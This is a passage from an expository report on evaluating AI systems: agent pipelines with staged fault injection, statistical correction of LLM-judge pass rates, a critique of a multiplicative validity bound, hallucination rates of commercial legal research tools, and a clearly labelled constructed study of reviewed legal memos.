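|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own at every stage | 47% | 30% | 0 of 6 |
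| Correct body tracking, then the agent's own | 53% | 33% | 0 of 6 |
| Correct data from every earlier stage | 93% | 83% | 3 of 6 |
| Correct data, with the comparison as a separate task | 100% | 73% | 4 of 6 |

Correcting the body tracking did not improve the result by more than the ordinary variation between trials, so bad tracking was not the only thing wrong. Bad tracking could still have contributed to the failure. If bad tracking and bad keypoints were each enough to spoil the result, correcting only one would not have fixed it. To learn whether bad tracking alone was enough to cause the failure, the researchers would have had to correct everything except the tracking.

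The correct tracking did make it possible to score two more stages against the scientists' results. Feature computation passed in 1 of 6 trials, compared with 6 of 6 when tested alone, and gait segmentation again passed in none. Registration may explain some of the drop in feature computation, because the agents' own registration code still ran between the two stages of tracking and feature computation.

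When all the earlier data were correct, the final comparison passed in half the trials. Codex did about as well as it had on the comparison alone, so its failures in the whole analysis seem to come from the data it received. Claude Code failed one trial of three after passing all three alone, which suggests that its code for the comparison had also become slightly worse, though one trial is weak evidence. The result traces most of the trouble to the six earlier stages but doesn't show which of them caused it.

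Neither replacement shows why an agent wrote a stage badly. The researchers changed the data after the agent had finished, so the code kept whatever shortcuts the agent had taken during the long task. A working pipeline would also rarely give a stage perfect data, so a final comparison that works on perfect data might still fail on data that are good but imperfect.

A factorial design can locate faults more precisely. *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (2026) tested models on applying a general scheme to the details of a particular case, using several images. Accuracy averaged 42.6% when the models did everything themselves. Supplying the correct scheme barely changed this, but supplying the correct details raised accuracy by 51 to 58 points, depending on where the evidence appeared. The researchers also supplied both together, so they could have detected a scheme that helped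 only once the details were right. A full design for the six earlier stages of the fly analysis would need 64 combinations, but these would reuse programs the agents had already written.

### Degrading the data on purpose

Researchers can also degrade intermediate data to see whether later stages recover. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested the language model GLM-5.2 on 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The model decided each case, audited its decision, then handled the case as an escalation. Each case came in four versions: intact, compressed with some detail lost, missing pieces, and containing conflicting information.

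With intact evidence, the three stages succeeded between 42% and 52% of the time. With degraded evidence, no stage succeeded on any case. All 141 machine-readable audits of degraded cases reported a problem, but none of the 112 machine-readable escalations recovered from it. Software could read a larger share of the outputs when the evidence was degraded, so a developer who checked only the format would have recorded an improvement. For example, 88% of audits were readable when the evidence conflicted, compared with 52% when it was intact.

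The zeros are less informative than they look because an output counted as a success only if software could read it and it gave a positive judgment of validity. A model that rightly declined to approve a case with missing evidence would score the same as one that made a mistake. On intact evidence, every readable output counted as a success, so the low baseline reflects only formatting failures. Rahman acknowledges that no independent person checked the outcomes and that the experiment ran only once.

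Rahman also points out that a stage may detect a problem without having the evidence it needs to fix it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied whether later steps had that evidence in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They had four small open models solve 120 math problems in a chain of four steps, and put a wrong number into the first step's output. Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy when each later step saw only the previous step's output, and 69% when the later steps could also see the original problem.

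To calculate these percentages, Bu and colleagues compared each faulty chain with a fault-free chain that had the same access to the problem. This mattered because seeing the problem again helped even without a fault, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 57% to 87%. If they had compared the faulty chain that could see the problem with the original chain that could not, the fault would have appeared harmless.

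The fault-free runs also show that dividing the work can lower accuracy by itself. Qwen3-14B solved 83% of the problems in a single step, compared with 57% in the original chain, and two of the other three models also did worse in the chain. All four ran with their reasoning mode off, so newer systems may lose less accuracy. The fly agents, by contrast, did worse when one task contained all the stages. In both studies, accuracy changed with how the researchers arranged the work, even where no error had passed from one stage to another.

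## Automated judges checked against people

A separate language model graded all 900 answers in the factorial experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. Evaluators often use such a model, called a judge, because people can't read thousands of outputs every time a system changes. To find out how far to trust the judge, evaluators have people label a small sample of outputs, the calibration set, and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge then scores a much larger set alone.

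The evaluator combines results from two stages, using the judge's error rates from the comparison with people to interpret its verdicts on the larger set. This link is easier to test than most because people and the judge label the same items, so every disagreement is visible. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the judge makes the same errors on outputs that people haven't labeled.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

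Suppose the judge marks each output as correct or incorrect. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect outputs that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of all outputs is correct, the judge's overall pass rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term covers correct outputs that the judge passes, and the second covers incorrect outputs that it passes by mistake. Solving for $\theta$ gives

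$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The correction divides by Youden's $J$, which is the judge's pass rate on correct outputs minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. A judge that passes everything has a $J$ of zero, so its 100% pass rate is no evidence about the system.

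Here is a constructed comparison of two systems, where B's wrong answers are more fluent than A's and the judge passes more of them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 82% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Corrected rate | 0.50 / 0.60 = 83.3% | 0.32 / 0.40 = 80% |

The judge ranks B above A, but A is better. The system under test is an effect modifier here, as the type of defect was for the reviewers of H and L.

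An evaluator who labeled only A's outputs and used the same error rates for B would get 0.52 / 0.60, or 86.7%, for B. This would widen B's false lead from 2 points to 3.3, because when two systems share one set of error rates, the corrected gap is always the raw gap divided by $J$. If the judge does better than chance, a shared correction therefore makes the gap look larger and can never change which system is ahead.

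### How much the human labels are worth

Prediction-powered inference uses the same small sample differently, by adding the average difference between the sample's human labels and the judge's verdicts to the judge's average on the large set. Suppose people label 300 outputs from each system. For A, people pass 250 of the 300 and the judge passes 240, a difference of 3.3 points. Adding this to the judge's 80% on the large set gives an estimate of 83.3%. For B, people pass 240 and the judge passes 246, so the estimate is 82% minus 2 points, or 80%.

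Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how this method relates to the Rogan-Gladen correction. Both have the form

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p - p_s)$$

where $h$ is the share that people pass in the sample, $p_s$ is the share that the judge passes in the sample, and $p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to $1/J$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is useless, that value is zero and only the human labels remain.

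Because the error rates come from a small sample, a corrected rate is uncertain even if the judge scores a million outputs. Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty forward with an approximate variance for the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that only the judge scores, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the labeled sample. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the first term in the brackets. Dividing by $J^2$ makes all three terms much larger if the judge is poor.

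In the constructed comparison, A leads by 3.3 points. The table gives the 95% margin of error on that lead if the judge scores a very large number of outputs, and the number of labels needed to shrink the margin to 3.3 points.

| Method | Margin with 300 labels per system | Labels needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates for A and B | 11.7 points | about 3,700 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.3 points | about 1,080 |
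| Human labels alone | 6.2 points | about 1,030 |
| PPI++ | 5.4 points | about 790 |

With 300 labels per system, none of the methods can establish that A is better. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ saves only about a quarter of the labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no verdicts like these.

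The Rogan-Gladen correction has a different advantage. It can use labels from a sample whose share of correct outputs differs from that of the outputs being evaluated. Suppose next month's requests are harder and only 60% of A's outputs are correct. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will pass 66% of them. With last month's labels, Rogan-Gladen gives 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%, which is correct. Prediction-powered inference gives 69.3%, and the old human labels alone still give 83.3%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that kept the true accuracy at 50% and varied the labeled sample's accuracy from 25% to 75%.

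How the two stages relate therefore depends on where the labeled outputs come from. If they are a fair sample of the outputs the claim is about, they are direct evidence for it, and the claim loses little support without the judge. If they come from an earlier month or another system, they support the claim only by providing an estimate of the judge's error rates, so the claim needs both stages.

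With a good enough judge, corrected verdicts can still be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. Lee and colleagues work out how good the judge must be. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 when half of the outputs are correct, and above about 0.89 when 80% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval. Votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect taste, which limits how often any judge can match them.

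The correction worked well on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, using a random 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest to check the result. Over 100 random splits, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Because each split drew both parts from the same pool of votes, the experiment did not test whether a judge's error rates stay the same for another model or a later month.

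### Judges that treat two systems differently

Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates on one model apply to another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels, and set aside a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Mistral Large's error rates varied by both model and subject.

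| Subject | Sensitivity, Gemma 3 | Sensitivity, Qwen 2.5 | Specificity, Gemma 3 | Specificity, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Biology | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Law | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Engineering | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5, as an evaluator might do with labels for an existing model but not for a new one. This correction put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates on that model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

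PPI++ correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that did not contain the true value. Using the other judge gave nearly the same overestimate, so the likely cause is that the labeled third of the questions happened to favor Gemma 3.

Unlike in the constructed comparison, the judges' bias here came mainly from sensitivity, the share of correct answers they accepted. Both judges rejected about a quarter of Gemma 3's correct biology answers and almost none of Qwen 2.5's. Part of this difference may arise because the judges assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key recorded only whether the final choice was right. If Gemma 3 often chose correctly after insufficient reasoning, the comparison counted the judges as wrong for following their instructions.

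Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. The math results show that this check can miss a problem. The interval for the difference in $J$ included zero for both judges, and the models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing the correction saves less labeling.

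A correct gap between two models is not good evidence that the judge is accurate. In law, Mistral Large's verdicts gave Gemma 3 an accuracy of 72% and Qwen 2.5 an accuracy of 70%, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. The gap was almost exactly right because both scores were too high by about 39 points.

The two models are small and older than current systems, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to newer judges. None of these experiments followed a judge over time, although evaluators often label one sample and use it for months. If the judge changes during that time, evaluators can run the new version on the outputs already labeled. A change in the system under test takes more work, because people have to label new outputs to find out whether its errors have become harder to spot.

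### Samples that are too small or count the wrong thing

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an automated judge to decide whether comments from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. In the labeled sample, the judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It then scored 65,704 pairs. To account for uncertainty, the study repeated its correction for the judge's errors 10,000 times, each time resampling the 82 papers and drawing new values for the judge's error rates.

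The second step matters because the corrected share depends heavily on a few errors. If the judge called 10% of pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. But 3 errors in 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The corrected share would be about 11% at the lower rate and about 1% at the higher one. The bootstrap accounts for this uncertainty, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

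With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalog. The labeled sample for the MovieLens film catalog had only 3 items that did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labeling form also showed people the judge's verdict, which nudges them to agree with it. This can make the judge look more accurate than it is, and no statistical correction based on those labels will reveal the problem.

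*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the defects in the work of deployed transaction agents. In one batch, it flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects. If we treat a defect as the positive result, the numerator of the correction for that batch is the share of items flagged, which is zero, plus the specificity minus one. This can't be positive, so the estimated number of defects is zero or less.

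When the judge flagged defects, the correction suggested that the true defect rate was three to six times higher than the flagged rate. This is only a rough illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity. The one-in-five figure also counted patterns of defects, whereas the flagged rate counted single turns in a conversation. A judge that catches a fifth of patterns may catch a different share of faulty turns, so the one-in-five figure can't reliably be used to correct the flagged rate.

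### Combining task generation, simulation and judging

In some evaluations of AI agents, one language model writes the tasks, another plays the user and a third judges the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

$V_1$ measures how closely the generated tasks match the ideal mix of tasks. It is one minus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any set of tasks. Caban estimates it as the share of tasks that experts accept. $V_2$ is an intraclass correlation between an agent's success with simulated users and its success with real ones, which compares the variation between tasks with the total variation in the measurements. $V_3$ measures agreement between the judge and a human reference, using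 a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha that corrects for chance agreement.

Under this formula, an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity at task generation, 20% at simulation and 25% at judging keeps at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban advises against using scores for consequential decisions without independent validation if this limit is 50% or lower, and recommends redesigning the evaluation if the limit is 30% or lower.

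Caban assumes that the layers are independent, treats each $V$ as a normalized signal-to-noise ratio, and asserts that these ratios multiply. Caban describes the result as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem, and doesn't define $V_{\text{total}}$ in a way that would let anyone measure it separately and check the inequality.

Signal-to-noise ratios don't always satisfy the inequality. Suppose the real differences between agents have a variance of 1, and two stages each add independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Each stage alone has a normalized ratio of 1 / 1.25, or 0.80, so the product is 0.64. But the noise variances add up to 0.50, so the true ratio for the two stages together is 1 / 1.50, or 0.67, which is above the supposed limit of 0.64. The product would be exact if an evaluator measured the second stage against the noisy output of the first, but Caban's procedure measures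 each layer separately.

The three quantities also measure different things. A total variation distance of 0.30 means the average score on the generated tasks is at most 30 points from the average on the ideal mix. The error could be zero if the agent does equally well on the tasks the generator produces too often and those it produces too rarely. This error adds to a score or subtracts from it, so there is no reason to multiply it by the other two quantities.

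The intraclass correlation depends on how varied the tasks are. If success rates have a variance of 0.04 across tasks, and measurement noise has a variance of 0.01 for both kinds of user, the correlation is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.80. On more uniform tasks, where success rates have a variance of 0.01, it falls to 0.50, although the simulator is just as accurate.

Agreement coefficients have a similar problem. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient for two raters, is 0.80 if half of the outputs are correct. If 95% are correct, kappa falls to 0.43 because chance agreement is much higher. With $V_1$ at 0.70 and $V_2$ at 0.80, Caban's limit would drop from 0.45 to 0.24, which would require a redesign, even though the judge's error rates have not changed and the Rogan-Gladen correction would still recover the true rate. Even uncorrected, the judge's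 pass rate would be 86%, only 9 points below the true rate.

Agreement can also be worse than chance. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health, with an alpha of -0.203. With this figure, the formula would give a negative upper limit, which is meaningless for a share of validity. Caban concludes that the concept needs a clearer definition before anyone can rate it reliably. The corrections for judges have the same problem, because sensitivity and specificity depend on people being able to settle which outputs are correct.

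Caban does not calculate a total for any real benchmark. Most benchmarks in the paper use a fixed rule to score results, such as running a set of software tests, so they have no second rater and $V_3$ is undefined. But the reasons for checking each layer do not depend on the formula. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. In another, a panel of three language models agreed with people less well (a kappa of 0.43) than a single GPT-4o-mini judge (0.57), while two people agreed with each other at 0.84. Of the 55 evaluation papers that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

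An evaluator who uses Youden's $J$ for both the simulator and the judge can multiply the two values to assess the stages together. For the simulator, $J$ is the agent's success rate with simulated users in cases where it succeeds with real ones, minus that rate in cases where it fails with real ones. If the simulator's $J$ is 0.80 and the judge's is 0.60, the judge's pass rate is 48 percentage points (0.80 × 0.60) higher for real successes than for real failures. This holds exactly if, given the simulated outcome, the judge's verdict does not depend on the real one. Caban already recommends running at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users. With several runs per task and human labels for the outcomes, an evaluator could use the same tasks to estimate both values of $J$ and test whether their product matches the observed difference in pass rates.

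## A legal research assistant with lawyer review

Automated judges are a poor fit for legal research because an answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided, so someone has to read the case to check. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) therefore used hand scoring to test three commercial research tools whose vendors had promised few or no hallucinations.

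### What vendors promised and what the tools did

All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation with the vendor's own legal database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Neither company published test results to support these claims.

The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them before the test. Of these, 80 were general questions of law, 70 concerned recent changes or differences between jurisdictions, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. It counted as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave no citations for its main points. Another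 scorer graded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with them 85% of the time.

| Tool | Launched | Tested | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | October 2023 | March to April 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | November 2023 | May 2024 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | January 2024 | March to April 2024 | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

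All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, partly because they answered fewer questions. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for the Westlaw tool and about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that complete answers from the Westlaw tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

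A rate of 17% on 202 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 23%. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use, but they are enough to refute a claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucination.

LexisNexis's claim may still be true if it means only that each link opens a real document. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. A link can work even when the statement it accompanies is wrong, and the advertisement gave no evidence that the links worked or that the statements were correct.

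The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* also classified the likely causes of each hallucination, sometimes more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of the Westlaw tool's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A lawyer who repeats the search might therefore catch more of Lexis+ AI's mistakes, while one who reads the cited cases might catch more of the Westlaw tool's. The study did not test reviewers, but a catch rate measured on one of these tools could easily be wrong for the other.

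The Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so a reviewer who only checked citations would miss the error. The researchers suspect that the software suppresses citations to cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law.

These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool before the preprint appeared. The benchmarking company Vals AI published a later test in October 2025. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT scored between 79% and 81% for accuracy on 210 research questions, compared with 71% for lawyers working without AI. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test does not show whether their products have improved. The lawyers did their own research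 and did not review drafts, so their 71% does not measure how well lawyers catch an AI system's mistakes.

Errors still reach courts. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a US federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, and LLRX warns that the Stanford-led study tested older versions of the products.

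### Good reviewers who check for the wrong defect

Reynolds's constructed example of an endpoint mismatch shows how a good review result can mislead an office that relies on lawyers to catch its tool's mistakes. In the example, a model answers 90% of benchmark questions correctly when it has the source text, and reviewers catch 99% of fabricated citations in drafts from a product that finds its own sources. The product also omits a controlling case, one a court must follow, on 20% of requests.

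If the office multiplied the model's 10% benchmark error rate by the reviewers' 1% miss rate for fabrications, it would expect one defective memo in 1,000. In the example, at least 200 are defective. Those 200 would still be defective even if the model answered every benchmark question correctly and the reviewers caught every fabricated citation.

Reynolds suggests repairing the chain by having lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request without looking at the product's output. Scorers can then count omissions as well as fabrications. Reviewers would either compare each memo with the list or search for missing cases themselves. Searching is more realistic for daily work, since an office that prepared a full list for every request would already have done much of the research. If reviewers had the list during the study but not afterward, the study would overstate how many omissions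 they catch in practice.

Reynolds also connects this example to the incomplete answers that made up more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's results. The comparison is loose because those answers were mostly refusals or statements without citations, which a user can see. Magesh and colleagues counted a true answer as correct even if it did not fully address the question, so an answer that left out an important case could have counted as accurate. Their figures do not measure how often the tools omitted controlling cases.

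### A constructed study of finished memos

Reynolds then works through a complete local study. All of its results are invented to show how the reasoning works and do not describe any real product.

An employment-law group in Ontario wants to use an application that drafts one-page research memos. It will accept only two types of request, those asking whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable and those asking how much notice a dismissed employee should reasonably have received. The group develops the configuration on older files, then freezes all of it, including the model, the database index, the prompts and the instructions for reviewers. It then tests the frozen configuration on 200 later requests of each type, with no more than one from any client file.

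Before the application writes anything, two lawyers independently list the controlling authorities for every request and record where they disagree. The application then writes two drafts for each request, one using ordinary search results and the other using results in which the group has inserted similar but legally irrelevant cases near the top. These insertions don't change the correct answer. Different lawyers review the two drafts, and scorers who don't know the condition grade each draft before and after review.

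A memo has a substantive defect if a citation leads to no source, a cited passage does not support the point, or a controlling authority is missing. The group will tolerate a defect rate of up to 3% after review. The study supports the claim if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no final memo contains a citation that leads to no source. The claim fails if the lower bound is above 3% or if any such citation remains. Any other result leaves the claim unresolved.

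| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | 95% bound | Dead citations left | Status of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
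| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The bounds are exact, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If the true defect rate were 3%, a sample of 200 memos would contain at most one defect only 1.6% of the time, so finding one defect is good evidence that the rate is lower. The sample would contain at most two defects 5.9% of the time, which is slightly more than the 5% that a 95% standard allows, so the second claim remains unresolved.

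The two outcomes differ by a single memo. If the group had planned to test 208 requests, the claim would have passed with two defects. But the group can't just add eight requests now, because testing until a claim passes raises the chance of approving a bad system. It would need either a new sample or a rule, set in advance, for extending the old one.

The test also often fails to approve good systems. An application with a true defect rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of producing at most one defect in 200 memos. Even at 0.5%, the chance is about 74%. An application well within the group's tolerance is therefore likely to be rated "unresolved", and the group should not read that result as a sign that the application is unsafe.

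Both reasonable-notice claims fail by a wide margin. After review, 9% of memos are defective with ordinary search results and 12% with the irrelevant cases added. Even the lower bounds on these rates are well above 3%, and the dead citations alone would have been enough to reject both claims.

Scoring each memo before and after review shows that the two request types differ modestly in how many drafts are defective and much more in how many of those drafts reviewers fix. With ordinary search results, 19% of termination-clause drafts and 26% of reasonable-notice drafts are defective. If reviewers introduced no new defects, they fixed 37 of the 38 defective termination-clause drafts but only 34 of the 52 defective reasonable-notice drafts. A forecast using the combined catch rate of 79% would put the final defect rates at 4% and 5.5%. The group would then have rejected the assistant for termination-clause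 requests, where it meets the group's standard, and underestimated the defect rate for reasonable-notice requests.

The exact bounds assume that the memos are independent, which is doubtful when the same few lawyers review many of them. Reynolds recommends that a real study use an analysis that accounts for this dependence. The group is also testing four claims at once. If the true rate were 3% in all four conditions, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 6.5%.

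The supported claim applies to termination-clause requests that meet the same criteria and go through the same configuration and review. It does not cover unreviewed drafts, about a fifth of which are defective. It also does not cover a later model or database index, which the study did not test.

The group still has to choose among the four options Reynolds lists: using no assistant, using one only for search suggestions, requiring line-by-line review of its drafts, or allowing a lighter check. The study measures only line-by-line review. It does not include lawyers writing memos without the application, so it cannot show whether a 9% defect rate is worse than the group's current rate. The lawyers' 71% accuracy in the Vals AI test used a different measure, but it is a reason not to assume that unaided work would meet a 3% standard.

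### Why the benchmark drops out

Suppose the developer had reported a high legal-reasoning score for the model inside this application. The termination-clause result alone would not confirm that score, because the same model also produced the reasonable-notice memos.

To estimate how the chance of a defect $D$ changes with a benchmark score $B$, one could fit a line with the slope

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(B, D)}{\mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

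With one frozen system, all 400 requests have the same value of $B$. Both the covariance and the variance are zero, so the slope is undefined, and testing another thousand requests would not change that.

The local study therefore replaces the benchmark for this decision. One defect in 200 memos would support the termination-clause claim just as well if the group discarded the benchmark score or learned that it had been low.

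To test the link between the benchmark and the memos, researchers would have to run several systems on the same requests, and Reynolds points out that each system then provides one observation of that link. Testing ten systems on 200 requests each gives ten observations, although the 200 requests make the estimate of each system's defect rate more precise. Products built on the same model may provide less evidence than their number suggests. For example, the Westlaw tool and the tools of a company that Thomson Reuters had bought all appeared to run on GPT-4.

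Such a study would need more systems than most offices could try. If scores and defect rates had a true correlation of -0.7, researchers would need about 14 independent systems for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With only six systems, an observed correlation of -0.7 would be compatible with a true correlation from -0.96 to 0.26. Researchers could use the same lists of controlling authorities for every system, but lawyers would have to review each system's drafts separately to find out whether the score also predicts defects in finished memos.

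Even a strong link might be too imprecise for the group's purpose. If defect rates varied between systems with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a score that had a correlation of -0.7 with defect rate would reduce the uncertainty to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. That is useful for choosing which products to test, but not for establishing that one of them has a defect rate below 3%.

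### The cost of testing locally

A local study avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. In the constructed example, two lawyers each prepare 400 lists of authorities. Other lawyers review 800 drafts line by line, and scorers make 1,600 assessments. If each review took 15 minutes, the reviews alone would take 200 hours. The results support a claim about one kind of request, in one office, with one version of the software. A small firm may not receive 200 suitable requests in a year, and its vendor may replace the model several times in that time.

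Reynolds replies that the group does not have to start again after an update. It can keep the requests, lists and scoring rules and collect new evidence only about what changed. A firm with fewer resources could audit a small number of closed files, run the application alongside its ordinary work without using the output, and keep a log of errors. This evidence would support only a narrower and more conditional use. Reynolds thinks a broad authorization takes a lot of resources to support because it covers so much.

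The arithmetic limits how far a firm can reduce the sample. To show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 3%, it needs at least 99 memos, all free of defects. If it accepts a rate of up to 10%, 29 memos without a defect are enough. The smaller sample could be reasonable for internal notes that a lawyer will research again, but probably not for court filings.

The reply about cost is a weaker answer to the complaint that local results are narrow. An office that follows this approach needs separate evidence for every new type of request and learns little about work it has not yet sampled. If it worked, a method that predicted performance on new kinds of task from existing test results would be much more useful.

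### Predicting failures from an ability profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proposes such a method, called ADeLe. The method starts from the premise that a benchmark average depends on how hard the questions are, so it is a poor guide to performance on questions of a different difficulty.

ADeLe rates each question by how much it demands of an AI system. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. The researchers wrote a detailed scale for each dimension and had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the scales to the questions. They then compared these ratings with a given model's correct answers to produce an ability profile, which shows how much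 the model can handle on each dimension.

The researchers trained a separate statistical model, called an assessor, for each AI system. The assessor uses a new question's demands to estimate whether the system will answer correctly. Earlier methods inferred abilities by comparing the average scores of many AI systems, but ADeLe can build a profile from one system's answers to individual questions. Once someone has rated the questions, evaluators can reuse existing test results.

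Demand ratings answer part of the argument about a constant benchmark score. Reynolds says that predicting which request will fail requires information that varies between requests, and demand ratings provide it. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they demand little reasoning and 75% when they demand more. If most termination-clause requests demand little reasoning and most reasonable-notice requests demand more, the model's profile would predict more defective drafts for reasonable notice, while its overall score would be the same for both.

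Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the method accurately predicts whether AI systems will succeed or fail on specific new tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A benchmark average can't support a claim that broad. The research also fits Reynolds's warning about shared labels, because the researchers trace part of the dispute over whether AI models can reason to tests that are all presented as measuring reasoning but require very different amounts of it.

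But predicting a language model's answer to a new question differs from predicting a defect in a reviewed memo. The law group's application also includes a search system, whose failures may have little to do with how much reasoning a request requires. In Magesh and colleagues' study, poor retrieval contributed to between 20% and 47% of the hallucinations, depending on the tool. A profile of the underlying model would not show that a database had failed to return the controlling case, so the group would need to profile the whole application or study its search results separately.

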